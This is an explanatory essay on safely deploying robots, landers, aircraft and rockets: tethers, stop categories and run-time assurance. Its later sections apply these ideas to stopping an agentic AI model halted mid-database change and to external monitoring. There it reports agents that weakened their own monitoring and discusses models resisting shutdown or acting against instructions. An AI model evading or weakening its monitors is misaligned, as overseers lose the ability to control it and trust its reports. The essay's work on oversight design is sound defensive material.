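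Engineers risk ordering errors whenever they move a network to a different robot. For *SONIC-X2*, another version for this robot, the developers had to reorder six waist and wrist joints before starting from the G1's network. A new network on the same robot can cause similar trouble. NVIDIA's *VLA Inference* warns that Sonic's encoded starting pose is specific to one saved version of the network, and that users who change the version need to replace the pose with a safe standing pose for the new one. Otherwise, the first command could have an unintended meaning.

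### The preflight check and the dry run

Before every live run, the X2 team's software checks the robot at rest. It compares the angle, speed and effort of each joint with permitted ranges. It also checks the body's tilt, the measured direction and strength of gravity, and whether the body is still. The limits on joint speed are tight because the joints shouldn't be moving yet, but the limit on body motion is looser because the robot sways slightly on its gantry. The software also confirms that every group of joints is sending data and that no other program is sending commands to the motors.

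This check could catch a badly positioned limb, a dead sensor or a forgotten program. Claude Opus and colleagues don't describe a run that it stopped, so the case for it here depends on what it measures. The check cannot test the policy, because the policy has not yet sent a command.

The operator then does a dry run on the gantry. The software runs the full live sequence but sends only the target angles for standing. Stiffness and damping (k_p and k_d in the torque equation above) are set to zero, so the commanded torque is zero whatever the target. This rehearses the start-up, the handover from AgiBot's own controller, the recording and the tilt monitor. If the dry run goes smoothly, the operator restarts the program with one option changed.

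A dry run without torque lets engineers rehearse nearly all the software before first activation. It would not have revealed a motor that responds late, nor the heading error, since the robot does not walk. NVIDIA's simpler *Quick Start* for the G1 recommends practising with the controls in MuJoCo, then asks for a clear safety zone and an operator ready to trigger an emergency stop. The X2 team's extra steps make sense for a robot on which nobody has run the policy before.

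### Two controllers commanding the same motors

AgiBot's own motion controller normally drives the X2's motors, and outside developers can only stop or restart it. A restart takes three to five seconds, during which the controller passes through several intermediate modes. Nothing holds the robot up if the new policy stops sending commands too early, and both controllers command the same joints if the policy continues too long.

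In the X2 team's early handovers, the two controllers sent the motors different targets for about 1.6 seconds, making them whir. The preflight check did not prevent this because it looked for competing programs only before the run, and the conflict arose as the policy handed control back.

Part of the problem was a script that opened a new connection every time it checked the controller's current mode, which limited it to about three checks a second. The team replaced it with a program that keeps the connection open and checks 20 times a second. The program waits until the controller reports the expected mode, since the controller can accept a request without having changed mode. The time in the troublesome intermediate mode fell from 1.60 to 0.20 seconds, and operators no longer noticed it. The figure measures time in that mode, not the force between the two controllers, so some overlap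 may remain.

They also had to change how the robot returned to its standing pose. At first, the software adjusted the target angles and the stiffness together, which made the hands and feet visibly vibrate. The vibration stopped when the software moved the joints first and changed the stiffness only once they were in place. A manufacturer can make handovers easier by providing a mode meant for outside software. On robots from Fourier, a Chinese maker, developers switch to a "User Command State" before sending joint commands, according to FFTAI's *Deploying RL Policy Example*.

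### How closely the robot matched its simulation

For the live runs, the team recorded three motions on the robot and repeated them in MuJoCo with the same network, software and limits. They then calculated the root-mean-square difference in angle over all 31 joints:

| Motion | Difference between simulation and robot |
|---|---|
| Arm gestures while standing | 3.88° |
| Walking a closed path with turns | 5.03° |
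| Walking with a turn in the middle | 7.27° |

These differences are small for a first transfer, but joint angles do not show whether a robot can balance. In the walk with a turn in the middle, the joints moved similarly, but the headings of the real and simulated robots drifted 166° apart. A strap restrained only the real robot, so the drift could come from the strap or from a poor model of the feet and floor. The recordings are not enough to tell which.

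When a run finishes, the software moves the joints to a standing pose over two seconds without using the policy. The simulated robot, which had no gantry, fell during this time, and after the gesture sequence it had pitched about 85° from vertical. The real robot stayed within a few degrees of upright because the gantry held it. The gantry's effect is clearest in those two seconds. While the policy was in control, the simulated robot walked without support, which suggests that the policy can balance but does not prove that it can do so on a real floor.

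Claude Opus and colleagues claim a good match between the simulation and the robot only for the joints and the body's motion sensor, not for friction, foot contact or free balance. They propose checking those other parts of the simulation directly with simple tests that run no policy, such as letting the robot sway on its strap or dropping a foot onto the floor. Engineers would also need to reduce the strap's support gradually before drawing conclusions about free walking.

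Other first runs had problems that a count of successes would miss. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a Unitree H1-2 humanoid got to its feet in all 10 trials with no tuning. Its joints then began to oscillate rapidly, and the researchers intervened as a precaution. They attributed the oscillation to a difference in damping between the simulator and the robot.

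Failures can also be hard to learn from. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports that a policy for the humanoid Digit failed to walk backwards on hardware. Simulators usually end an attempt once a fall is certain, so the policy gets little training on what follows, and its commands become erratic when the real robot reaches that point. Data from such a fall therefore reflect the erratic commands as much as the mismatch between simulator and robot that caused it.

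### How a safety limit changes the robot under test

For early runs on the X2, the team limited each joint's target to within 0.30 radians (about 17°) of its standing angle. This continually clipped the commands to every wrist joint and to the joints that rotate the shoulders, though the limit had seemed cautious. The log did not show the clipping because it recorded the policy's output before the software applied the limit. The team eventually widened the limit to 0.80 radians (about 46°).

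The limit reduced torque as well as movement. Suppose a joint has a stiffness of 20 newton-metres per radian and is at rest 0.2 radians from its standing angle. If the policy outputs a target of 0.6 radians, the motor applies 20 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 8 newton-metres. If the software cuts the target to 0.3, the motor applies only 2. The policy then receives sensor readings from a joint that responded much more weakly than in training.

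Changing one part of a robot can also affect how the rest of it moves. The team filtered rapid changes out of the commands. Stronger filtering made the upper body steadier, but the legs worked harder to keep the robot balanced. More generally, Aljalbout and colleagues say that engineers often add safety mechanisms to the real robot without simulating them, which widens the reality gap.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured this effect with robot arms. They trained policies on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks, then added a moving obstacle. Without a safety system, the arm completed 91% of the tasks on average. With a common type of safety filter, which steers the arm away from the obstacle, it completed 4%. The detours took the arm into positions missing from the demonstrations, where the policy performed badly.

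Their own filter keeps the arm on its intended path and only slows or stops it. The arm completed 69% or 72% of the tasks, depending on whether the filter allowed gentle contact. With the filter apparently switched off, the same system completed 70%, so the filter had little effect on task completion. The researchers had also left speed out of the policy's inputs so that a slow arm would not be unfamiliar to it. This method suits an arm on a fixed base better than a walking robot, which may fall if it stops mid-step.

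A safety limit therefore changes the system under test whenever the policy reaches it, and may account for the behaviour engineers see, whether good or bad. Engineers can check by recording each command before and after the limit is applied. In a similar check on the K1, Kolesnichenko and colleagues found that their first policy reached a torque limit in 8.1% of control steps during a forward lunge, and the retrained one in 1.1%. It is better still to include the limit in training, as they did, or at least in the last simulation before the hardware run.

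Widening a limit also calls for new tests, because the policy can make movements that the old limit prevented. On the X2, raising the limit from 0.30 to 0.80 radians more than doubled the permitted range. The three recordings still used a filter and a fairly cautious limit, so they do not show how the motors behave when the policy commands full torque.

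## Tethers and gantries, and what they hide

A tether limits where a machine can go and how hard it can fall, but does not limit its speed or force. This makes it useful for machines that cannot start slowly, such as walking robots and rockets. Tethered tests often also need a fence to keep people away, because the machine can still hit anyone within reach at full speed.

A tether can also damage the machine it is meant to save. Suppose a robot of mass m falls a distance h before its strap tightens, and the strap then stretches by d as it brings the robot to a stop. The strap has to absorb an energy of mg(h + d), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so its average pull is:

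F = mg(1 + h/d)

If a 47 kg humanoid falls 10 cm before its strap tightens, and the strap then stretches by 2 cm, the average pull is six times the robot's weight, or about 2,800 newtons. With 10 cm of stretch, the average pull is twice the weight. Engineers therefore keep the slack short, or add something that stretches or crushes.

### Tethered hover tests

Morpheus was an uncrewed NASA test lander, about 3 m wide, with a single engine that burned methane and liquid oxygen. *The Tailoring of Traditional Systems Engineering for the Morpheus Project* (Devolites and Hart, 2013) describes three main test stages. For a hot-fire test, a crane hung the lander about 6 m above a concrete pad, and straps from below held it still while the engine ran. For a tether test, the team left off the lower straps. The lander typically climbed 1.5 m, hovered, and came down until the tether took its weight again.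 The last stage was free flight.

The lander first steered itself in the tether tests, using its sensors to control the engine's tilt and throttle. The team fitted an aluminium piston and cylinder between the crane and the lander, with cardboard honeycomb inside to soften the jolt if the engine stopped and the lander dropped.

Olansen, Munday and colleagues (2012) report in *Morpheus* that during the second tether test, on 27 April 2011, an electrical fault left the lander's throttle fully open just after ignition. The elastic cords holding the lander pulled unevenly and tipped it over. The software and the ground team both sent shutdown commands, but these worked by closing the throttle valve, which was stuck. After 13 seconds of erratic flight, the team cut the thrust through a separate wired system. The lander was undamaged because it was still hanging from the crane.

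The same test showed that the software was misreading the motion sensor, rotating its measurements by 90 degrees. Extensive simulation had missed this error. Crain, Bishop and colleagues explain in *Approach-Phase Precision Landing with Hazard Relative Navigation* that the programmers had built the simulation from the same incomplete document as the flight software. The first tether test had also missed it, because the lander never got off its tether. Either fault would probably have destroyed the lander in free flight. The team corrected both and tested again within a week.

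### The Morpheus crash

An upgraded Morpheus lander went through 14 tether tests between March and August 2012. The team worked through control problems that some of the tests revealed, and the longest test included more than a minute of engine time. The lander aborted its first free flight, on 7 August, at a height of 0.3 m and crashed on its second two days later.

*Morpheus Free Flight 2 Test Failure Investigation* (Munday and Olansen, 2012) reconstructs the flight from the data the lander sent to the ground. About 0.6 seconds after the guidance system took control, the flight computer stopped receiving data from the inertial measurement unit, which senses rotation and acceleration. The software flagged the data as bad but kept steering by the last values, much like the cruise missile that relied on an old speed reading. Those values included a slight rotation, and the computer kept correcting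 for it until the lander turned over. Morpheus reached a height of about 5 m and hit the ground upside down four seconds after the data stopped, injuring nobody.

The investigators traced the failure to the sensor unit or its connection to the flight computer, but could not tell from the wreckage and data which part had broken. Their leading explanation is that vibration near the ground had gradually weakened a component. The vibration is strong there because the engine's noise and exhaust reflect off the pad and back at the vehicle. In the tether tests, the engine had ignited about 6 m up, where the vibration was far weaker. This lander's engine had run for roughly 850 seconds in total, but only 14 of those were in the strong vibration near the ground.

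The crane had therefore supplied something besides protection, namely height. Before the first free flight, no test had combined self-steering with ignition at ground level:

| Test | Could the lander steer itself? | Did the engine ignite at ground level? |
|---|---|---|
| Hot fire, strapped in the air | No | No |
| Tethered hover | Yes | No |
| Short firing, chained to the pad | No | Yes |
| Free flight | Yes | Yes |
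| Tethered take-off and landing, added after the crash | Yes | Yes |

The tether hid only part of the vibration. In April 2012 the team had chained the lander to the pad and fired the engine for about five seconds. From that test they knew the vibration would briefly exceed the sensor unit's qualification limits. They accepted the risk because those limits came from three-minute tests, while a launch would exceed them for only a few seconds. On their risk list, they rated such damage as unlikely, with a severity of 3 on a scale where 5 meant losing the vehicle. Their reasoning was plausible for a single launch but weaker for repeated ones, since short exposures can add up to fatigue, and the lander failed on its third ignition at ground level.

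The tether did not cause the lack of a working backup either. Morpheus carried a second inertial measurement unit, and the team had simulated switching to it but never tried this on the vehicle. Shortly before the flight that destroyed the lander, they found that the second unit was malfunctioning and disabled it. A tether test would have been a good place to practise the switch. In June 2013 the team flew the replacement lander on one tether test entirely on the backup and switched to it in mid-air during another.

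The replacement had about 70 changes, including better cables and mounts that isolated the sensors from vibration. Engineers also added a trench to the launch pad to carry the exhaust away, which Spaceflight Now reports reduced launch vibration. HobbySpace's *Morpheus lander does takeoff and landing test* reports that in November 2013 the lander, still tethered, took off from the ground and landed on it for the first time. It made 13 free flights between December 2013 and December 2014. These results support the vibration explanation but cannot confirm it, because the team changed so much at once.

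An earlier tethered take-off might not have revealed the weak part, since the old lander had already survived two ignitions on the ground. But if the part had failed during the tethered take-off, a crane might have caught the lander.

### When the support causes the danger

A tether can also put a machine into a condition its controller cannot handle. People often cite two videos from 2025 as examples and tend to mix them up.

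The first video spread in May and appears to show a Unitree H1, a 1.8 m humanoid, thrashing while suspended in a Chinese factory. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, two engineers dodged its blows, then one of them repositioned the suspension device, which had slipped, and switched the robot off. Heise online suspects a code error. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* relays another theory, that the tether upset the robot's balance and it reacted as if it were falling. Unitree had not confirmed either explanation.

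The second video, from July, shows a robot owned by REK, a robot-fighting company in San Francisco, flailing on its harness until it pulls down the crane. Cix Liv, who posted the clip, blamed human error: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Futurism's *I'm so sorry* identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, while Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, calls it an H1 and notes that nobody had independently verified the clip. Liv knew what the team had run, but also had a reason to seek attention, having asked viewers to make the video go viral to pay for repairs. Liv was explaining only the July incident, so applying the same explanation to the factory robot is a guess.

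The physics makes Liv's explanation credible. A standing robot behaves like a pendulum balanced on its end. If θ is a small lean and l is the distance from the pivot to the centre of mass, gravity accelerates the lean by:

(g/l) × θ

For a robot hanging from a strap, the sign is reversed:

−(g/l) × θ

Gravity pulls a hanging robot back towards vertical, so corrections meant for a standing robot can make it swing further. Its feet also have no floor to push against, so when it throws a leg forward to catch itself, its torso turns the other way. The policy may respond to that tilt with another large movement. It was trained almost entirely on the ground and has had little chance to learn a better response.

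The H1's maximum joint torque is 360 newton-metres, according to New Atlas, enough to exert 900 newtons at 0.4 m from the joint. That is about twice the robot's weight, so a frame that can hold the robot hanging still may tip over when the robot thrashes.

Instructions for other robots warn of the same hazard. *Handling the Robot*, by the university robot-soccer team B-Human, tells people not to lift a robot in its walking mode, because the learned policies may start harmful motions when the robot is off the ground. Unitree's *GO1 User Manual* (2021) has a similar warning for a four-legged robot.

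The remedy is to reorder the steps so that the robot's feet touch the floor before its motion controller starts. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1*, a distributor's guide, has operators switch the robot on while it hangs, lower it until its feet touch the floor, and only then start its motion mode and remove the rope. Fourier likewise has users lower its GR3 humanoid to the ground before switching to the learned policy. The robot can hang clear of the floor during the earlier steps, and AgiBot's *Startup Guide* recommends this for powering on the X2.

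### Withdrawing the support by degrees

Fixed gantries also hinder a robot that is learning on hardware, because they restrict its movement and drag it off balance. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced the gantry with a robot arm. Four elastic ropes ran from the arm to the shoulders of ToddlerBot, a 56 cm, 3.4 kg humanoid, as it walked on a treadmill. A sensor on the arm measured the pull of the ropes.

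The arm yielded when the robot moved horizontally, but the arm's height followed a fixed schedule. It came down by 2 cm over 50,000 control steps, which reduced its support almost to zero. If the robot leaned too far or pulled hard sideways, the arm lifted it so it could start again.

The researchers first trained the walking policy with domain randomisation, in 1,000 simulated environments. The network received an extra list of numbers that summarised each environment's physical properties. On the real robot, they kept the network fixed and adjusted only this list, using a reward for matching a target speed:

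reward = exp(−100 × (v − v_target)²)

An exact match earns 1, and an error of 0.1 m/s earns 0.37. The robot stayed roughly in place on the treadmill, so the researchers used the belt's speed as v. After 20 minutes of practice, the robot walked about twice as fast as it had with the policy straight from simulation.

They also compared different ways of using the arm. For the final tests they set it at its lowest height, let it follow the robot horizontally, and ran the treadmill at 0.15 m/s:

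| Arm during training | Vertical force on the arm in the test | Sideways tilt of the torso |
|---|---|---|
| Height fixed high | 2.40 N | 0.151 rad |
| Height fixed low | 3.24 N | 0.199 rad |
| Lowered gradually, fixed horizontally | 2.30 N | 0.170 rad |
| Lowered gradually, following the robot | 0.95 N | 0.093 rad |

The robot weighs about 33 newtons, so with the full method the force on the arm was about 3% of the robot's weight. When the arm stayed high, the reward rose quickly during training because the robot was exploiting the support. It collapsed once the researchers lowered the arm for the test. When the arm was low from the start, the robot fell often and produced poor training data. Each result comes from only three runs, and some varied widely, so the advantage of gradual lowering is better established than the exact figures.

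In a second task, the robot hung by ropes from the arm and, within 15 minutes, learned from scratch to swing itself by moving its legs. It learned better when the arm moved in time with the swing for part of the training than when the arm stayed still. The task required the ropes, so the robot never had to do without them.

For walking, the ropes stayed attached even in the final tests, so the experiment shows that the robot came to need little support, but not that it could walk without any. ToddlerBot is also light enough that falls do little damage. For larger humanoids, Hu and colleagues suggest an industrial arm or a force-sensing crane. They had to design the schedule by hand for each task, and a heavier robot would leave less room for error.

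### What the support is carrying

A tight strap prevents a hard fall but may carry much of the robot's weight. Adding slack lets the robot stand by itself but, by the formula above, also makes the jolt harder if it falls. Engineers have to decide how much risk of hardware damage to accept for a more realistic test.

Partial support can also make a test harder in some ways. If the strap pulls upwards with force T, the floor carries only mg − T. With half the robot's weight on the strap, the legs have much less to hold up, but the feet have only half their usual grip and slip more easily. A stumble in this condition may be poor evidence of how the robot would walk alone.

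A force sensor in the strap can measure how much weight the strap is taking. But a support may also help in ways the sensor would miss, such as by providing height, as the crane did for Morpheus. The X2's gantry kept it upright while the software moved its joints after the policy had finished. Similarly, a sandbox may be blocking harmful actions that a model would otherwise carry out.

Before removing any support, engineers therefore need to ask what forces it bears, what else it does, and what will happen without it. Some robots need the support to make an emergency stop usable. Unitree's *Guidelines for Installation and Use of Protective Brackets/Ropes* warn that using the emergency stop without the frame and rope will seriously damage the robot, so operators need another way to stop it safely once the rope comes off.

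## Stopping a system that has no safe resting position

A robot arm's brakes can hold it in almost any position, so stopping it is usually safe. A walking robot without a support strap may fall when it stops, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. Before the first run, engineers have to plan what such a machine will do once someone decides to stop it.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists them for the company's arms:

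- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control, then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop, because the motors no longer guide the machine as it slows. According to a manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, each joint in a robot arm may brake as fast as it can, so the arm can leave its programmed path. The gripper might then hit a fixture that the programmed path would have avoided.

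A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path but depends on the motors and their software, so a timer limits how long they have to stop it. On ABB's IRC5 controller, the power goes off after about one second, according to ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. An arm slowing evenly from 2 m/s over that second would travel another metre, so installers have to allow for that distance when placing the guards.

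*Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 stops for emergency shutdown and reserves them for changes of operating mode. Ruling them out for emergencies makes sense, because a category 2 stop leaves the machine powered and a fault could set it moving again. But limiting them to mode changes is too narrow for modern robots. Some of Universal Robots' category 2 stops are SS2 stops, in which a safety function keeps checking that the arm stays still. This lets a robot pause while someone is nearby and resume quickly afterwards.

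Cutting the power stops a bolted-down arm because electricity typically holds its brakes open. Springs close them when the current fails, whether someone pressed a button or the building lost power. But a suction gripper may drop its part, and an arm that has pinned someone against a table will keep them there until a colleague releases the brakes.

### Why a walking robot falls

Most humanoid robots have no brakes in their legs, so their joints go slack when the power goes off. The robot could then fall on the person who pressed the stop button. If a 47 kg robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 370 joules, more than 30 times the energy of the light arm moving at 2 m/s in the earlier example.

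Locking the joints is not much better if the robot is moving. To come to rest in one step, a walking robot has to put its foot at a distance d ahead of its centre of mass:

d = v √(l/g)

Here v is the robot's forward speed, l the height of its centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s, with a centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground, the distance is 30 cm. If the joints lock when the foot is only 10 cm ahead, the robot will topple over it.

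The best stop for a walking robot resembles a category 1 stop. The controller has the robot take a last step or two and lower its body into a crouch or onto a seat, then cuts the power. This takes a few seconds and requires working sensors, motors and control software. But the operator may be stopping the robot because one of these has failed. Engineers therefore also need to keep people further away than the robot can fall, and accept that some stops will damage it.

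No published ISO standard yet covers industrial robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. MTA's proposal for one, *ISO NP 25785-1*, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots and that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute, and by mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. Drafts normally go through at least one more round of national voting before publication. The German standards body DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt the future standard in Germany and Europe. Until ISO publishes it, manufacturers have to justify their own choice of stop through a risk assessment.

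### Handing control to a simpler system

An aircraft in flight needs a controller until it lands. Turning off the engine leaves it gliding, and turning off the flight computer can be worse. The F-16, for instance, is unstable by design and needs constant computer corrections to fly. If an experimental controller behaves incorrectly, something else has to take over.

Run-time assurance is a way to prepare a fallback in advance. A complex controller, such as a learned policy, performs the task, while a separate monitor compares the machine's condition with fixed limits many times a second. If the machine reaches a limit, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have thoroughly analysed. The simpler controller may be unable to perform the original task, because it only has to return the machine to a condition from which someone can decide what to do next.

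The limits have to leave enough room for the recovery. Suppose an aircraft is descending and the backup controller can pull up with a net upward acceleration a. If the switch takes a time t, the aircraft loses this much height before it stops descending:

h = vt + v²/2a

In this formula, v is the rate of descent. With a half-second delay and a pull-up of four times the acceleration due to gravity, an aircraft descending at 50 m/s needs 57 m of height to recover, and one descending at 100 m/s needs 177 m. A monitor that always switched at 100 m would interrupt the slower descent unnecessarily and fail to save the aircraft in the faster one. Engineers therefore set the limit according to what the backup can still recover from, so the monitor may switch well before anything looks wrong.

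The backup also has to be ready to take over immediately. AgiBot's own controller needs several seconds to restart on the X2, and an unsupported robot would fall before then. If the monitor uses the same sensors as the complex controller, a single fault can mislead both. The frozen readings that overturned Morpheus showed only a slight rotation, so a monitor relying on them might not have reacted.

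Run-time assurance lets engineers test a controller that they cannot prove safe, but it protects only against dangers they have expressed as limits on quantities they can measure reliably. A controller can stay within every limit and still do its task badly.

### Learned policies in a fighter aircraft

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to test different flight control systems. Its automatic "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When a safety trip activates, it disconnects the experimental controller, and a safety pilot takes over with the ordinary F-16 controls. In 2022 engineers upgraded the aircraft's computers to run learned policies but left the safety trips unchanged.

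Flying these policies required independent control. According to Edwards Air Force Base, home to the school, high risk and a lack of independent control had historically kept machine learning out of such aircraft. On the X-62A, safety pilots can disconnect the policy themselves, without waiting for a limit to trip.

The developers trained their policies in simulation. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents. The company then tested its policies in three phases before flight. In early December 2022, four companies' AI agents flew the X-62A in tests over a 17-hour period (Trimble, *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*). A programme manager from DARPA, the US military research agency, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations, according to The Aviationist's *Artificial Intelligence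 Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA* (2023).

The safety trips also made testing faster. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could update a policy with flight data and fly it again within hours. The trusted part of the aircraft had not changed, so a new policy did not require a new safety case for everything around it. DARPA says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023.

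In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Edwards Air Force Base reported that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during these fights. Officials withheld the win-loss ratio for national security reasons, according to a Breaking Defense article reposted by journalofdailypages.

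These results are encouraging, but they come from only 21 flights. The pilots never used their switch, so the flights do not show whether they could have intervened in time. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. At that distance, the automatic limits probably offer more protection than a pilot's reactions. The pilots' record also does not show how often a safety trip disconnected a policy.

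The Air Force still kept pilots aboard for later tests. *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, February 2026) described flights with missile-evasion software that test pilots could disconnect. An aircraft with nobody aboard would need backup software able to fly it home and land it, or a remote pilot with a reliable connection, because disconnecting the learned policy would otherwise leave the aircraft without a controller.

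### Destroying a rocket to protect people

A large rocket usually has no backup that can bring it back safely. If it goes off course, the priority is to keep it and its debris away from people. Before launch, engineers work out where wreckage could fall at each moment of the flight and clear ships, aircraft and people from that area. They also set boundaries that the rocket may not cross.

A flight termination system enforces those boundaries. On many rockets it fires explosive charges that split the propellant tanks, which ends the thrust and disperses the fuel. Other vehicles shut off their engines. The system has its own power supply and works independently of the computer that steers the rocket, since that computer may be the part that has failed. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground sends the command by radio. In newer systems, such as the one SpaceX has used on its Falcon 9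 since 2017, an onboard computer issues the command if the rocket's position and speed break rules written before launch.

The decision has to be quick. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket climbing at 45° and 1,000 m/s would come down roughly 100 km ahead if its engines stopped. One more second of thrust, at an acceleration of 20 m/s², would move that point about 4 km further. Waiting until a failure is certain could let the wreckage reach a town, while an overly sensitive system could destroy a healthy rocket. Engineers accept some risk of losing a healthy rocket because it has no crew, whereas the wreckage could hit people in the town.

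A flight termination system can work as designed and still fail to end a flight promptly. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship lost control during its first full test flight. The onboard system fired its charges, but the rocket did not break up until about 40 seconds later because engineers had misjudged the charges' effect on it. SpaceX strengthened the system and qualified it again before the next flight.

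The Morpheus team also needed an independent stop when their lander's throttle valve stuck open. In any machine, a stop that depends on the faulty part may not work.

### An agentic model halted halfway through a database change

Operators can halt an agentic model without damaging it, since it doesn't have to support weight or maintain speed. But halting it partway through a task may leave the systems it was changing in a worse condition than if it had never started or had been allowed to finish.

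Suppose a company asks a model to convert 10,000 subscription prices from dollars to cents for a new billing program. The model writes a script that multiplies the prices by 100 in batches of 1,000. Each batch is a transaction, which is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. During the fifth batch, an operator realises that the old billing program is still in use and decides to stop the work. The stop categories have rough equivalents here:

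| How the operator stops the work | Effect on the fifth batch | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the model and its script at once | The database cancels it | 4,000 prices in cents, 6,000 in dollars |
| Lets the batch finish, records the position, then removes access | The script completes it | 5,000 prices in each unit, with a record of which |
| Pauses the script and leaves its access in place | It stays open and may block other programs | 4,000 completed changes, and the script can resume |

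None of these leaves the company in a safe state. If the old billing program runs that night, it will read a converted $25 subscription as $2,500. If a colleague restarts the script from the beginning, the same price will become 250,000. The operator also has to pause billing until someone repairs the prices.

The company could have avoided the mixed prices by putting all 10,000 changes in one transaction. The database would then have restored every price when the script stopped. However, a long transaction can block other programs, which is one reason to split large jobs into batches. A transaction also covers only the database, so cancelling it would not recall any emails the model had already sent customers about their new prices.

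Operators can stop new actions by ending the loop in which the model issues commands and receives results, but work the model has already started may continue. A script it started on the database server, for example, may keep converting prices after the model has stopped. The model may also have scheduled a job for later or given part of the task to another agent. Operators therefore need a list of everything the model has started and a way to stop each item.

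Withdrawing access means cancelling the passwords, keys and permissions the model uses. This can block a forgotten script even if nobody knows where it is running. It works best if the model has its own account, because cancelling an employee's account that the model uses also locks out the employee. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) recommends giving each agent a distinct identity and only the access it needs, with ordinary software rather than AI making the access decisions. Operators have to check that the withdrawal worked, because some keys stay valid until they expire, even after access is withdrawn, and the model might have obtained others.

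Undoing the work is a separate job that may take much longer. The company could restore a backup from before the conversion, but this would erase any changes customers had made since. If staff had a record of which prices were converted, they could instead divide only those by 100. Otherwise they would have to guess, because a price of 1,500 might be $15 in cents or an expensive business subscription in dollars. Some actions, such as publishing private data, cannot be undone.

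If the operator withdraws access too early, the script may be unable to finish a batch or restore the old prices, but waiting for an orderly finish gives a misbehaving model longer to do harm. Operators can reasonably let the current batch finish after a routine mistake. If the model may be acting against instructions, they should cut its access at once and have someone else do the repairs from a different account.

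Based on this example, a reasonable definition of a safe state for an agentic model is that nothing the model started is still running, it no longer has access, and staff know the condition of everything it changed and have contained any continuing harm. Whether operators can reach that state depends largely on decisions they made before the task began, such as how to divide it into transactions and what to record.

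### Control from outside the model

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. It prohibits them from resisting correction, modification or shutdown by authorised people (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Agents to which a model delegates work must also obey shutdown instructions, which partly addresses the problem of work continuing elsewhere after the model stops. The code would count any violation as a failure (Reuters, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). This is meant to discourage models from going to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and plans to use a revised version in developing models from 2027.

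A code of this kind relies on training models to cooperate. This would help with an orderly stop, because a cooperative model can report its progress and what it has left running. But training may not always produce the intended behaviour, and a model that resists shutdown is already violating the code.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, therefore wants controls outside the model as well. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he argues that companies should treat models like employees who have access to important systems and might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He wants an authorised person to always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, and every meaningful action to leave a record that the model cannot alter. Such a record would help staff undo a half-finished change.

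This resembles run-time assurance, with ordinary software as the monitor. In the database example, the monitor could block the model from changing more than 1,000 prices without approval, then cancel any unfinished transaction and withdraw the model's access. Nadella warns against relying on one opaque model to watch another, and the X-62A's fixed limits support using simple monitors instead. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, so the model should also not have permission to change its monitor.

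Choosing the limits is harder for an agentic model than for an aircraft. An aircraft's height and speed have a known relationship to the risk of a crash, but the harm from a model's command depends on its context. For example, multiplying a price by 100 is correct if the new billing program is running and a serious mistake if the old one is. A monitor could count the changed prices without detecting which program will read them. An operator who knows which program is running may notice the mistake only after several batches, so operators need a tested way to repair what the model has done, even if they can stop it at any time.

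## Widening the tested range step by step, as in first flights

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so test teams begin in the conditions they are most confident about and make each flight only a little more demanding than the last. Engineers call this envelope expansion because each step widens the range of conditions in which the aircraft has behaved acceptably.

The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Experimental Flight Testing Guidance* (2025) lists weight, centre of gravity, temperature, speed and altitude among the dimensions of an envelope. Five values of each would give 3,125 combinations, far too many to fly, so teams choose a limited number of test points. They usually change one quantity at a time. The limits also depend on each other. For example, stall speed, below which the wings no longer provide enough lift, rises with the square root of weight. An aircraft that stalls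 at 120 knots when nearly empty will stall at 144 knots when fuel makes it 44% heavier.

A cruise missile crashed on its first flight because its operators combined two demanding conditions, a heavy fuel load and low-altitude terrain following. A speaker who followed the missile in a chase aircraft describes the crash in the Flight Test Safety Committee talk on first flights. The propulsion engineers saw full power and the aerodynamics engineers saw a steady angle between the wing and the airflow, so neither group was alarmed. But the angle was at its permitted maximum, where drag was so high that even full power could not maintain speed. The missile slowed and sank until it hit the ground. A higher, gentler flight would have burned off fuel and shown the team how the missile performed.

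### Testing on the ground

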